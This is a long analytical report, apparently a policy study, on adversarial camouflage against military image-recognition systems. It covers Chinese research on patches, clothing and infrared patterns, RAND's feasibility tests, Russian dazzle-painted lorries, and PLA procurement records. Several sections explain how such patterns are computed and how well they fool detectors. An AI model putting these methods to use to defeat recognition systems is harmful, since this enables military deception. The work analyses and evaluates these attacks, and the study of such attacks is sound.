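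Li and colleagues measured how closely the patterns matched the background in colour and structure. The concealment term improved both measures in all three landscapes, but the success rate against YOLOv5 fell from 91.1 to 83.6 per cent in the desert, from 92.6 to 87.3 on grass and from 87.9 to 84.9 on a highway. A loss of 3 to 8 points seems small, but each landscape had only ten test backgrounds, no people judged the patterns, and YOLOv5 was probably the detector that the program had trained against. On the model Audi, a pattern from the same method cut YOLOv5's average precision to 0.44, compared with 0.09 in the simulator. The team does not report printing and testing the three landscape patterns.

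Clothing is harder to pattern than a car because it bends with the body. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a shirt and trousers to hide a person from moving drones. Seven of the nine researchers were at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, including Yan Shihui, who also belonged to a state laboratory for vehicle safety. The other two were Liu Hu, at that laboratory, and Geng Youming, at a vocational college in Hebei. Unlike the Army researchers behind Adv-Camou, this civilian team states a military purpose, which is to shield personnel from automatic detection.

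The researchers' program renders a moving human figure from all sides and at several sizes, with lighting estimated from the background. It adjusts the pattern to keep a detector from drawing a confident "person" box over the figure's true position. It also makes the pattern look like military camouflage by keeping the colours close to a palette that includes jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey, and the local contrast near a chosen level.

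In computer tests, the clothing hid the person from Faster R-CNN, the detector used to compute the pattern, in 93 per cent of cases. Without the varied sizes, the rate was 59 per cent. It was 66 per cent on YOLOv8 and 40 per cent on YOLOv3, which the program had not used. Yan and colleagues also used a drone to film a person wearing the printed clothes, and report that the attack still worked as the pose, angle and distance changed.

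The program rendered only views from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, which is low for a drone. A drone flying at 100 m would have to be about 300 m away to see a person at 18 degrees, and one directly overhead would see a view that the program never rendered.

The military colours raised the pattern's colour similarity to the surroundings from 64 to 75 per cent. Yan and colleagues give no results without the two camouflage terms, so readers cannot tell how much those terms reduce the success rate. They also say the clothing is harder for people to detect, but report no test with human observers.

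*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) instead uses image-editing software to restyle a vehicle in a photograph so that it matches its surroundings and still fools detectors. The study reports that the designs are less conspicuous than earlier ones and work in the physical world. But the method edits a flat picture and does not model the vehicle's shape or the camera's movement, so it lacks the main advantage of computing a pattern in three dimensions.

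## Would it work against real reconnaissance, and what would it change in battle?

Most tests of adversarial camouflage measure only a model's score on a set of pictures. Chen Yuwei, of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, a research institute of the state aircraft industry, used a wargame in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022) to estimate what a working pattern would do to an air attack. Chen concluded that such patterns could interrupt an enemy's whole chain of operations and make the mission fail. This bold claim rests on one published result with the pattern and one without.

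### A wargame with recognition turned down

Chen starts from the kill chain, the six steps of an attack in US targeting doctrine:

1. Find: sensors search an area, and software or staff pick out possible targets.
2. Fix: sensors look more closely to establish what each target is and exactly where it is.
3. Track: sensors keep following the target.
4. Target: the staff set priorities, choose when and how to strike, and estimate the harm to bystanders.
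5. Engage: forces carry out the strike.
6. Assess: the staff judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it.

Armed forces want AI to shorten the kill chain by speeding up the steps that involve a lot of data. Chen argues that adversarial patterns would lengthen four steps: find, fix, target and assess. If the software never identifies the target, the fix step isn't completed and the strike doesn't happen.

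A pattern on the target reaches the software through a camera, in the find and fix steps. After that, the chain mostly passes along labels and positions. Chen suggests that the pattern could also attack the software that ranks targets or plans the strike, but that software works from a list, so a pattern computed to mislead an image model can affect it only by making the list wrong. In the assess step, a camera may look at the target again, which gives the pattern another chance to mislead the software.

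The game used *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial simulation. A blue force attacked a red airfield with F-35 fighters, guided by satellites, an E-3 early-warning aircraft and an RQ-180 reconnaissance drone. Red protected the airfield with air defences and F-22 fighters.

| Measure | No pattern | Pattern on the airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect the target | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Time to locate it | 1 second | 705 seconds |
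| Ammunition used | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Mission time | about 6 minutes | about 31 minutes |
| Outcome | target destroyed | attack abandoned |

With the pattern in place, the drone had to fly to within about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) of the target to identify it. Red's air defences shot the drone down, red realised an attack was coming, and the blue commander gave up. The 31 minutes are therefore the time blue took to fail. If the detection and location times ran one after the other, they account for almost 18 of the 25 extra minutes.

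Chen's simulation assumed that the pattern would reduce recognition. A coefficient of 1 meant that blue's reconnaissance could fully detect and identify the target. For the run with the pattern, the software set the coefficient to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. Chen doesn't report that value, although a drone at 0.1 could barely detect or identify the target and one at 0.9 would be hardly impaired. The simulation contained no computed pattern, photograph or recognition model, so it shows only what might follow if a pattern worked.

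The choice of target also helped the pattern. An airfield doesn't move, so blue could have taken its coordinates from satellite images long before the attack. Blue's commander knew from other intelligence that there was a target in the area, but kept sending the drone closer until the software recognised it. Nobody on the blue side seems to have looked at the pictures, in which a person would have recognised an airfield. The game fits a mobile missile launcher better, because a launcher's known position soon goes out of date.

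### Height, angle and weather

At the end of 2022, RAND, a US research organisation, published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined a US force searching for one valuable enemy target with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. They found that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies. They also judged that simpler deception is often cheaper, more practical and more effective. They did not study patterns that create false targets.

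In the camera test, a drone filmed a Jeep with printed patches from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m) as it drove through dense foliage and open desert. The researchers had full knowledge of the three detectors, which favours the attacker. Patches added digitally to images cut detection to almost nothing. On the real Jeep, patches could still make the software report two objects instead of one at 100 feet (30 m). Above roughly that height, the camera could not resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

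Zhang and colleagues at RAND expect that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against reconnaissance from much farther away, such as 250 km. This may be too pessimistic, because the pattern's visibility depends on how much ground each pixel covers. A camera sharp enough to identify a vehicle from 250 km would also record more of the pattern's detail than the drone's camera could.

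They also argue that near-perfect camouflage would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames a second, a pattern that works in 99 per cent of frames fails about every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough for software to build a track. This assumes that failures in different frames are independent. If they were, the chance of ten seconds without a detection would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could go undetected for much longer.

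Newer trials had mixed results at greater heights. Woo and Lee filmed a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on car roofs from a drone at 60 m, about twice the height at which RAND's patches failed. The patch cut YOLOv3's objectness score to 21 per cent of normal in the shade, but only to 51 and 75 per cent in two tests in the sun. From a building at about 40 m, it worked nearly as well on moving cars as on parked ones. The attackers again knew the detector, and a lower score does not always mean that the detector misses the car.

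In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the effect faded quickly with height. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. With the camera almost overhead, a printable decal succeeded in 69 per cent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 m, but in only 4 per cent at 50 to 63 m. Across all heights, success also fell as the camera's angle from vertical increased, from 29 per cent within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees.

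Part of the difficulty is that one pattern has to work in every picture the enemy might take. Shrestha and colleagues compared patches computed for a single picture with a patch computed for all their training pictures. Neither kind was limited to printable colours. On average, the single-picture patches erased 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, while the general patch erased 6.5 per cent. An impressive picture of a vehicle vanishing may therefore show a patch that would work only in that picture.

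Weather seems to be a smaller problem than height. Woo and Lee simulated rain, snow, fog, changes in brightness and autumn colours on their test pictures. The roof patch lowered the detector's scores by 64 per cent in these pictures, compared with 73 per cent in the originals. The simulated weather harmed the detector more than the patch. Without any patch, the detector's mean average precision fell from 56 to 34 per cent. A roof patch computed with weather included did worse, lowering the scores by only 54 per cent with or without the simulated weather.

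None of these trials lasted long enough to measure how wear and dirt would affect the camouflage. Woo and Lee printed their patches on coated paper, which would not last long on an army lorry. Mud hides parts of a pattern, and dust and sunlight shift its colours, so the pattern would probably become less effective over weeks of use.

### A model the attacker has never seen

An army can test its pattern only on models it has, and the enemy's will probably not be among them. The RAND team measured the cost of this ignorance on a small classifier for everyday objects, which labelled 73 per cent of its pictures correctly before the attack:

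| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Even an attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data could defeat the classifier. But the test favored the attacker, who could change every pixel of the image file. The pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and RAND's researchers suspect the pictures were so alike that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the real one. A substitute for a secret military system, trained on different pictures from different sensors, would probably resemble its target less.

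A recent Chinese study gives stronger evidence that patches can transfer. In *A Transferable Adversarial Patch Generation Method for Object Detection*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) computed patches meant to hide people from several detectors at once. They work at Wuhan University, a civilian institution, and the national science foundation funded the research. Attacks on several models usually add up the models' losses with fixed weights. But models differ in how easily and how quickly a pattern fools them, so the resulting patch can work well on some and badly on others. Yan Qinglong's team adjusts the weights during the computation, using one factor for progress across all the detectors and another for progress on each.

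The table shows the detectors' remaining accuracy scores in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 72.7 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 61.5 | 52.9 |
| Computed on YOLOv3 alone | 36.5 | 15.1 | 44.4 | 57.4 | 38.8 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN alone | 7.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| Several detectors, simple sum | 12.3 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 41.4 | 38.9 |
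| Several detectors, adjusted weights | 5.9 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 |

The most interesting result is for DETR, a transformer-based detector. The researchers computed single-detector patches for every other model in their comparison but not for DETR, so they probably left it out of the joint computation too. If so, their patch cut the score of a detector it had not been computed on to 8.9, compared with 52.9 for a grey patch. How well a patch transfers also depends heavily on the substitute model used to make it. The patch made on Faster R-CNN alone transferred well to every other detector, but the one made on YOLOv3 transferred poorly.

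Printing weakened the attack here too. With the best patch, the six detectors other than DETR scored an average of 6 per cent on image files and 24 per cent on real videos. The main test set also consists of photographs of pedestrians, in which a patch covers far more pixels than it would on a lorry seen from the air. The results suggest that not knowing the enemy's model is a smaller obstacle than distance, at least when the enemy uses a familiar kind of detector.

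Most of these detectors are old, and the evidence on current systems is thinner. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports that its patterns reduced detections of people across a range of modern real-time detectors. The patterns resemble ordinary splinter camouflage. A program scatters points over a surface, gives each point the area nearest to it, and colours the areas from a fixed palette. It then moves only the points to make the detector less effective. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* also reports that its vehicle designs fooled detectors that had not been used to compute them.

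Reconnaissance software may come to include vision-language models, which take in a picture and answer questions about it. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what it calls the first camouflage attack on such models in self-driving cars. It suggests that the newer type of model has the same kind of weakness. But the view from a car is much closer and lower than from a reconnaissance aircraft, so the paper is weak evidence about military use.

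### Heat, radar and radio

Printed colour patterns are designed to fool cameras, but armed forces also search with infrared, radar and radio receivers. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), a study of detectors that combine visible light and infrared, states that patterns made only for visible light inevitably fail in infrared.

Researchers in the PLA have worked on this problem. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, designed one patch for both kinds of camera. Three of the four were at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and the fourth, Ma Chao, was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Their method relies on the fact that dark colours warm up more in the sun than light ones, so a colour pattern is also a heat pattern. They describe the surface temperature by

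T = ( αG / (εσ) + T_air⁴ )^(1/4)

Here α is the share of sunlight that the colour absorbs, G is the sunlight's strength and T_air is the air temperature in kelvin. The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates heat, and σ is a physical constant. Black absorbs about 90 per cent of sunlight and white about 20 per cent.

Long and colleagues printed colour charts on foam boards and photographed them with a normal and an infrared camera at the same time. They trained a small neural network on the paired photos to predict how bright each colour looks in infrared. A program then pastes a colour patch into ordinary pictures and its predicted infrared version into infrared ones, and changes the colours until the detector's confidence falls in both. For the physical test, they put 1.2 m foam boards on car roofs and filmed them with two types of commercial drone that carry both kinds of camera.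 They report that the attack worked across different distances, viewing angles and scenes.

The formula also shows that the heat pattern depends on sunlight. With air at 20°C, an emissivity of 0.95 and strong sunlight of 800 watts per square metre, it gives 106°C for black and 46°C for white. Real surfaces stay cooler, because the formula leaves out the heat that moving air carries away, but the contrast is large. Under thick cloud, with 100 watts per square metre, the temperatures are 35°C and 24°C. At night there is no sunlight, so every colour settles at the same temperature and the pattern disappears, just when an infrared camera is most useful. A foam board also holds less heat than a steel roof over a warm engine, so paint on a vehicle might behave differently.

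*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* presents a different attack, CamoShift, on detectors that combine a visible and an infrared camera. These detectors rely on an object appearing in the same place in both images. CamoShift breaks this alignment, so that the visible and infrared evidence conflicts. Its visible part is also less conspicuous than that of earlier patches for both bands. Such attacks weaken the argument that a second camera is enough protection, at least by day.

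Radar is different because it responds to shape and material. RAND's researchers simulated corner reflectors, small metal shapes that send radar waves straight back and appear as bright spots. Reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, but they had no effect when scattered at random. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score rose to 56 per cent. The bright spots also attract attention to vehicles that are meant to stay hidden.

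The signals test is RAND's clearest case of simple deception beating a computed attack. Software identified the speaker in 82 per cent of Mandarin voice clips. The computed attack lowered this to 70 per cent, while adding static lowered it to 56 and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the computed attack was designed to disrupt transcription rather than speaker recognition. Zhang and colleagues warned that newer attacks on voice software were becoming more practical.

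Adversarial camouflage is less effective against a force that combines its sensors. Suppose a camera, a radar and a radio receiver each find a launcher 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and a camouflage pattern cuts the camera's rate to 10 per cent. If two of the three have to agree, the chance of finding the launcher falls only from 97 to 83 per cent. If a single detection is enough, it falls from 99.9 to 99.1 per cent, but the force then has to deal with every sensor's false alarms.

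Real sensors do not always fail independently, and the software that combines their data can be poor. RAND's example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A camouflage pattern that makes software keep changing a vehicle's label could cause the same problem in a badly designed military system. A better system, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, keeps tracking an object even when its label changes.

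### Analysts and retraining

People can spot a garish pattern that fools software, but only if they look at the picture. In RAND's scenario, sensors collect so much data that analysts can examine only a small share of it, and they check the targets the AI reports. These checks catch false alarms but do little against a pattern that hides a vehicle, because the software never passes the picture on. An analyst is most likely to find such a vehicle through a random check, or because another sensor reported something at the same place.

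Once someone notices the pattern, the defender can retrain its AI. RAND's team estimated that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing new software takes hours. They could not estimate how long it would take to discover the attack, which depends on luck and on how often people check the system. They concluded that an attacker can use a given pattern only until the enemy discovers it.

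Splitting the training data to prepare a replacement model in advance can leave each model less accurate under attack. The RAND team considered dividing the data between several models and keeping some of the models in reserve, in case the enemy stole the one in use. Models trained on a third of the data each were only 10 to 12 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all of it.

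Training a detector against patches in general, rather than the enemy's specific design, also seems to give limited protection. Yan and colleagues at Wuhan attacked a version of Faster R-CNN protected by PBCAT, a form of adversarial training, and their best patch left it with a score of 24.7 per cent, compared with 15.4 per cent without the defence. Both are far below the 61.5 per cent that the undefended model scored against a grey patch. Training on the exact pattern would probably help much more, as it did with RAND's reflectors, but the defender needs examples of it first.

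### Stripes, tyres and decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers some field evidence, though none from the PLA. In early June 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described photographs of Russian army lorries with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green paint. The patterns resemble First World War dazzle paint, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* links the lorries to Ukraine's growing use of medium-range drones against supply routes far behind the front.

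These stripes are probably not adversarial camouflage in the strict sense, since there is no sign that anyone computed them to fool a model. They are meant to work by being unusual. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, quoted in RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a notice from his radio navigation laboratory, said that the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images the classifier was trained on. In RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026), he added that an AI may not recognise a striped lorry because such lorries are unlikely to appear in its training data.

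Humphreys also expected any particular paint pattern to work only briefly, because the other side can retrain its classifier on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. The AI experts in Chapple's Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty article, *Zebra Trucks*, agreed. Newdick notes that a drone could even learn to seek out the stripes. The paint is also much easier for people to see, and human operators still approve the critical decisions of many AI-assisted drones.

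Both sides have to work to keep up. A crew can repaint a lorry in an afternoon, while the enemy has to find and photograph the new pattern, label the pictures and update its drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, made a similar point in 2024 about the tyres that Russia began laying on parked bombers in 2023. Moore said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft, and that programmers could spend a great deal of time on such tricks for very little gain.

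These reports show that an army under attack from AI-assisted drones thought it worth trying to disguise lorries with stripes of ordinary paint and bombers with old tyres. They don't measure how many of these vehicles and aircraft escaped attack as a result. The choice of materials fits RAND's view that simple deception is often more practical. A Chinese computed pattern would therefore have to outperform random stripes to justify the extra effort.

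Ukrainian decoys suggest that camouflage can be useful even if the enemy eventually sees through it. Ukrainian troops build false weapons from painted wood, metal and parts of wrecked equipment. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* explains that these decoys don't need much detail because both sides rely on cheap drones with low-resolution video. By the time the enemy recognises a decoy, the real unit has often had time to fire or move. A camouflage pattern that delays recognition by a few minutes could help in the same way.

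The delay is more useful to a target that can move than to a fixed one such as an airfield. In the 705 seconds that blue took to locate the airfield in Chen's game, a lorry at 40 km/h would travel almost 8 km. But a lorry has room for only a small pattern, and RAND's researchers thought that patterns large enough to work against long-range reconnaissance were feasible only for targets that rarely move. Adversarial camouflage is therefore most promising for a vehicle watched by a small, low-flying drone, because the camera can resolve the pattern and a short delay may be enough for the vehicle to get away.

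## Has any of it reached PLA units, training or procurement?

PLA units train with decoys, and Chinese firms sell camouflage nets and false-signal generators, according to Singer and Graham's Defense One article. Two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe contracts that the PLA and its suppliers have awarded for jamming equipment that uses AI. None of the three describes a PLA vehicle, ship or aircraft carrying a pattern computed to fool a recognition model.

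A computed pattern on a unit's equipment would be much clearer evidence that the unit had enemy AI in mind than nets, decoys or jammers would be, because such a pattern has little use except against software. Discussions of counter-AI warfare often group all of these together because they can all make software fail. But multispectral camouflage, which hides an object from several kinds of sensor at once, such as cameras, heat sensors and radar, also works against an enemy without AI. So do decoys, which imitate the object somewhere else, and jammers, which overwhelm a receiver with noise or feed it false signals. A unit that owns this equipment may therefore not have had AI in mind when it got it.

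| | Exercises | Products on sale | Purchasing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed patterns | None described | None described | None reported |
| Camouflage and decoys | Decoy guns, false unit signatures, fake targets for drone crews | Nets, suits, coatings, smoke, reflectors, inflatable decoys | None reported, but the searches would miss most of them |
| Jamming and false signals | Possibly part of the false signatures | Signal generators, decoy rounds, jamming simulators | Dozens of contracts in 2020, further requests in 2023 and 2024 |

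### Decoys in exercises

The best-documented case is a night exercise at Zhurihe, a PLA training ground in the Gobi Desert. Blue, playing the enemy, fired in waves on the artillery of Red, the home side, and smoke rose from batteries Blue believed it had destroyed. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, exercise control stopped the action and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units.

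The Red commander said afterwards that Red had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. According to Singer and Graham, these fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, so Blue fired at false targets and revealed where its guns were.

Decoys like these waste an enemy's fire and help reveal its guns, whether or not the enemy uses AI. Suppose Red has 18 real guns and 36 decoys, and Blue cannot tell them apart. Blue has to fire at all 54 positions to be sure of hitting the real guns, so it wastes two-thirds of its fire. Each wasted shot also helps Red find Blue's guns, because a radar can track a shell in flight and calculate where it came from.

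It is hard to tell whether the decoys deceived any AI. Singer and Graham quote only the words "professional stand-ins" from the commander, so the claim that AI made Blue's mistakes may be the commander's or their own. They also don't explain what Blue's software did. It may have picked out the decoys in the sensor data, or officers may have done that and used software only to assign guns to targets. An exercise report could settle this by giving the software's label and confidence for each decoy, and by stating whether people who looked at the same data made the same mistake, since a good ordinary decoy could fool people as well as software.

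Blue was also a training opponent, presumably with Chinese equipment, so even a clear success against its software would be weak evidence that the same deception would work against another military's. The strike took place in the dark, so a printed colour pattern would probably have added little. The "stand-ins" presumably imitated heat, radar echoes or radio signals.

In August 2023 a PLA Air Force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills in unmasking targets, and its pilots had to tell the decoys from the real equipment. The drill tested the pilots' ability to see through deception, and Singer and Graham mention no recognition software in it. It does show that an ordinary flying unit had fake targets to practise on.

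Their other examples are further from use in the field. PLA air-defence units give priority in training to aircraft that come in at very low altitude, but the role of AI in this comes from Chinese studies, which treat it as a fight that pits decoys and false signatures against AI-aided recognition. A 2024 study proposes a framework for underwater drones attacking a surface vessel to detect and ignore acoustic decoys, which imitate the noise of a ship.

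In April 2025 *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and recommended adding deception to simulations, so that officers would practise spotting bad advice from an AI and overruling it. Later commentary proposed wargames that let instructors see when an officer overrides an algorithm that is wrong and hear the officer's reasons. Singer and Graham do not name a unit that has adopted these proposals.

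### What Chinese firms sell

The products that Singer and Graham list include nothing that they describe as a pattern computed against AI. The camouflage, decoys and electronic-warfare equipment come from five firms:

| Firm | Products |
|---|---|
| Huaqin Technology | Multispectral camouflage against radar, infrared and visual detection |
| Yangzhou Spark | Camouflage nets and suits, stealth coatings, radar-absorbing materials, smoke generators, signature simulators, radar reflectors |
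| JX Gauss | Full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts that work by remote control |
| Chengdu M&S Electronics | Generators of false target signals, radar decoy rounds, simulators that play back hostile radar and radio signals |
| Balu Electronics | Simulators for jamming communications |

Most of these are familiar kinds of military equipment, and Singer and Graham connect them with AI because they change the data an AI would receive. That is reasonable, since RAND's plain metal reflectors weakened a radar detector without any computed pattern. An inflatable radar vehicle with moving parts may also fool a person or program analysing video for longer than a rigid dummy would. But a firm can sell such equipment to an army that has never thought about neural networks, so the catalogues are poor evidence that anyone designed it for counter-AI warfare.

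They are also weak evidence about what the PLA owns, because Singer and Graham describe what the firms advertise and name no buyers. Some of the electronic equipment may be meant for practice, since a simulator that recreates a crowded electromagnetic environment is useful for training a military's own radio and radar crews.

RealSafe, software from the Chinese firm RealAI, is the only listed product that clearly builds inputs to fool a model. It automatically generates test cases designed to make a customer's model fail, and RealAI markets it as a defence. Singer and Graham argue that tools of this kind also improve the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. That is plausible, but testing a customer's own model in software is far short of painting a vehicle to fool an enemy's model.

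### The Huiyan contest

A contest links the PLA more directly to attacks on recognition software. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, organised the "Huiyan Action" (roughly, "discerning eyes") national challenge in "intelligent algorithm confrontation". Yang and colleagues at the launch-vehicle academy got the pictures of tanks, warships and aircraft in their paper from this contest. They submitted the paper in November 2024, so the data was probably available by then.

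Yang and colleagues do not describe the contest's tasks or rules. Its name is ambiguous, because *duikang* can mean "confrontation" or "adversarial", as in "adversarial example". Contestants may have attacked a recognition model, defended one, or done both. An ordinary set of labelled pictures, split into training and test sets, would suit any of these tasks. The false label "car" was probably the academy's own idea, since Yang and colleagues had to add the pictures of civilian cars from a separate collection.

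In *The PLA's AI Competitions* (2020), Clay argues that AI contests run by the PLA's equipment departments bring new people and ideas into its research and purchasing, and let it deal directly with young innovators inside and outside the force. They may also help it recruit graduates with technical skills. A university and a learned society organised the Huiyan contest, so it is less clear that a good entry could lead to a purchase. Clay was also writing several years before Yang and colleagues used the data.

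The contest did supply an arms developer with military pictures for research on attacks. Four of the developer's five researchers on the paper, all but Yang Wei, list AI security and adversarial technology among their main fields. This suggests that work on the subject is continuing there, though it is still at the research stage.

### The contracts of 2020

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) starts from 66,207 purchasing notices that PLA units and state-owned defence firms published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About 21,000 of them announced equipment contracts, of which some 18,000 were public. The researchers identified 343 of the public contracts, or 1.9 per cent, as related to AI.

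They sorted these contracts into seven categories: autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, training, command and control, and target recognition. Neither camouflage against AI nor protection from adversarial attack has its own category. CSET's summary reports growing investment in information operations and in adaptive radar systems to jam and blind US sensors and networks.

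Fedasiuk gives more detail on the jamming in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, an opinion article about the same contracts. Dozens of them were for AI systems for cognitive electronic warfare, in which software analyses an opponent's signals and adapts the jamming to them. PLA units and state-backed institutes also ordered "microwave reconnaissance jamming drones" and electromagnetic weapons that swarms of small drones would carry into enemy airspace.

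The purchased systems use AI against an enemy's radar and communications. They could also deprive an enemy's AI of data or cut its links, which would fit the PLA writers' idea of a soft kill. But an adaptive jammer works just as well against a radar whose operators read the screen themselves, so the contracts do not show that the buyers meant to target AI.

Fedasiuk also mentions vulnerability fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many odd or malformed inputs to make it fail. This resembles the search for a model's weak spots, but fuzzing is usually used to find faults in ordinary code, and a recognition model can mistake a tank for a car even when its code has no faults.

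Fedasiuk states that none of the nearly 350 contracts focused on building resilient networks or secure datasets. If 1 per cent of the PLA's AI contracts had been for this purpose, a random sample of 343 would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of containing none (0.99 to the power of 343). Such contracts were therefore probably rare among the public ones. This reasoning does not extend to secret contracts, because the PLA is more likely to classify sensitive work.

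The study's search method limited what it could find. Fedasiuk and colleagues began by searching contract names for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "intelligent", "unmanned", "computer vision" and "learning". This would find a contract for an "intelligent camouflage system" but miss one for a camouflage net or a patterned coating. It would also miss one for "adversarial example generation software", because the Chinese for that phrase contains none of the 14 terms.

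### The requests of 2023 and 2024

The later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), uses a much larger set of documents to examine what the PLA wanted. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, a large subset of which the researchers reviewed by hand. They report no request for adversarial attacks on an enemy's models or for camouflage against AI.

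Several requests were instead for ways to find hidden targets. One was for better target recognition and "de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel". Others were for software to remove background clutter from sensor returns and to help missiles tell their targets from that clutter. The PLA also wanted to combine data from satellites, drones, thermal cameras and other sensors, which would make it harder for an opponent to hide something by fooling only one of them.

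The PLA again asked for work on jamming, and as in 2020, the targets were signals and links. It wanted AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, a library of interference algorithms, and research on identifying signals in order to jam them. It also wanted intelligent algorithms to counter an enemy's jamming.

The closest thing to protection against physical deception appears in requests for face recognition at military installations. Some specified "anti-spoofing features" or "liveness" detection, which check that the camera is looking at a living person rather than, for example, a photograph. These checks counter a known trick at a gate, but they would not help a drone recognise a lorry patterned to deceive it.

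Requests for deepfake detection are similar. One called for four detection models and three benchmark datasets for recognising swapped faces and heads in pictures or video. Such a system guards against false media rather than inputs computed to mislead the detector itself. The PLA also asked for AI tools to find "cyber backdoors", but this most likely means hidden ways into software or networks, not backdoors in AI models.

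The 2023 and 2024 requests include many for network security, such as intrusion detection and "honeypots" that lure intruders so defenders can watch them. This looks like a change from 2020, when Fedasiuk found no contracts focused on resilient networks. But Fedasiuk counted contracts rather than reading requests, and the two studies selected their documents differently, so the difference may come from the methods.

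Probasco and colleagues chose to look at command, communications, computers, cyber operations, intelligence, reconnaissance and targeting, a list that does not include hiding one's own vehicles. They also largely left out requests for robotics and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover later. They counted a project as relevant if it might involve AI-enabled systems, suitable hardware or data, so a plain request for nets or coatings would not qualify. A request for a coating that fools AI might qualify, but only if the notice mentioned that purpose.

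### What public purchasing records leave out

A quarter of the 2020 notices were confidential or secret. The share was much higher among notices of requirements, in which the PLA and its suppliers state what they need, than among announcements of finished deals. Fedasiuk and colleagues' figures give these shares:

| Type of notice | Total | Confidential or secret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 5,620 | 2,915 | 52% |
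| Request for bids | 10,691 | 3,183 | 30% |
| Contract award | 21,086 | 2,513 | 12% |
| Inquiry | 12,931 | 663 | 5% |

A military would probably classify a plan to defeat a particular enemy's reconnaissance software, so the public notices are unlikely to mention one. But Probasco and colleagues found surprisingly open requests for space, cyber and psychological operations, and suggest that the PLA published them to reach commercial firms that do not usually work for it. Because the PLA was so open about these subjects, the absence of counter-AI camouflage from the collection is weak evidence that it was not seeking it from those firms.

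A purchase would not prove use either. State arms makers, research institutes and theatre commands awarded most of the 18,354 public contracts of 2020, and the PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726. Many of the later requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked or that units adopted.

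Conversely, a unit could adopt adversarial camouflage without leaving a recognisable contract. Researchers at the PLA's own academies can compute the patterns, and a workshop can apply them with paint or printed film. The accounts would then list only the materials, not their purpose.

Photographs would be better evidence, because a pattern has to be visible to a camera to have any effect. Outsiders learned about Russia's striped lorries from pictures. But an enemy that sees a pattern in peacetime can train its software to recognise it, so the PLA would have good reason to keep an effective design off its vehicles until a war began.

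## How do Chinese researchers protect their own systems from such attacks?

The PLA wants software that can find hidden targets, but it would have the same kinds of weakness as an enemy's software. A pattern that makes a detector miss a lorry could work on a Chinese drone as well as a foreign one. Chinese authors have discussed this danger since at least 2020, and some researchers working on defences belong to the armed forces or the defence industry.

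### What Chinese authors fear

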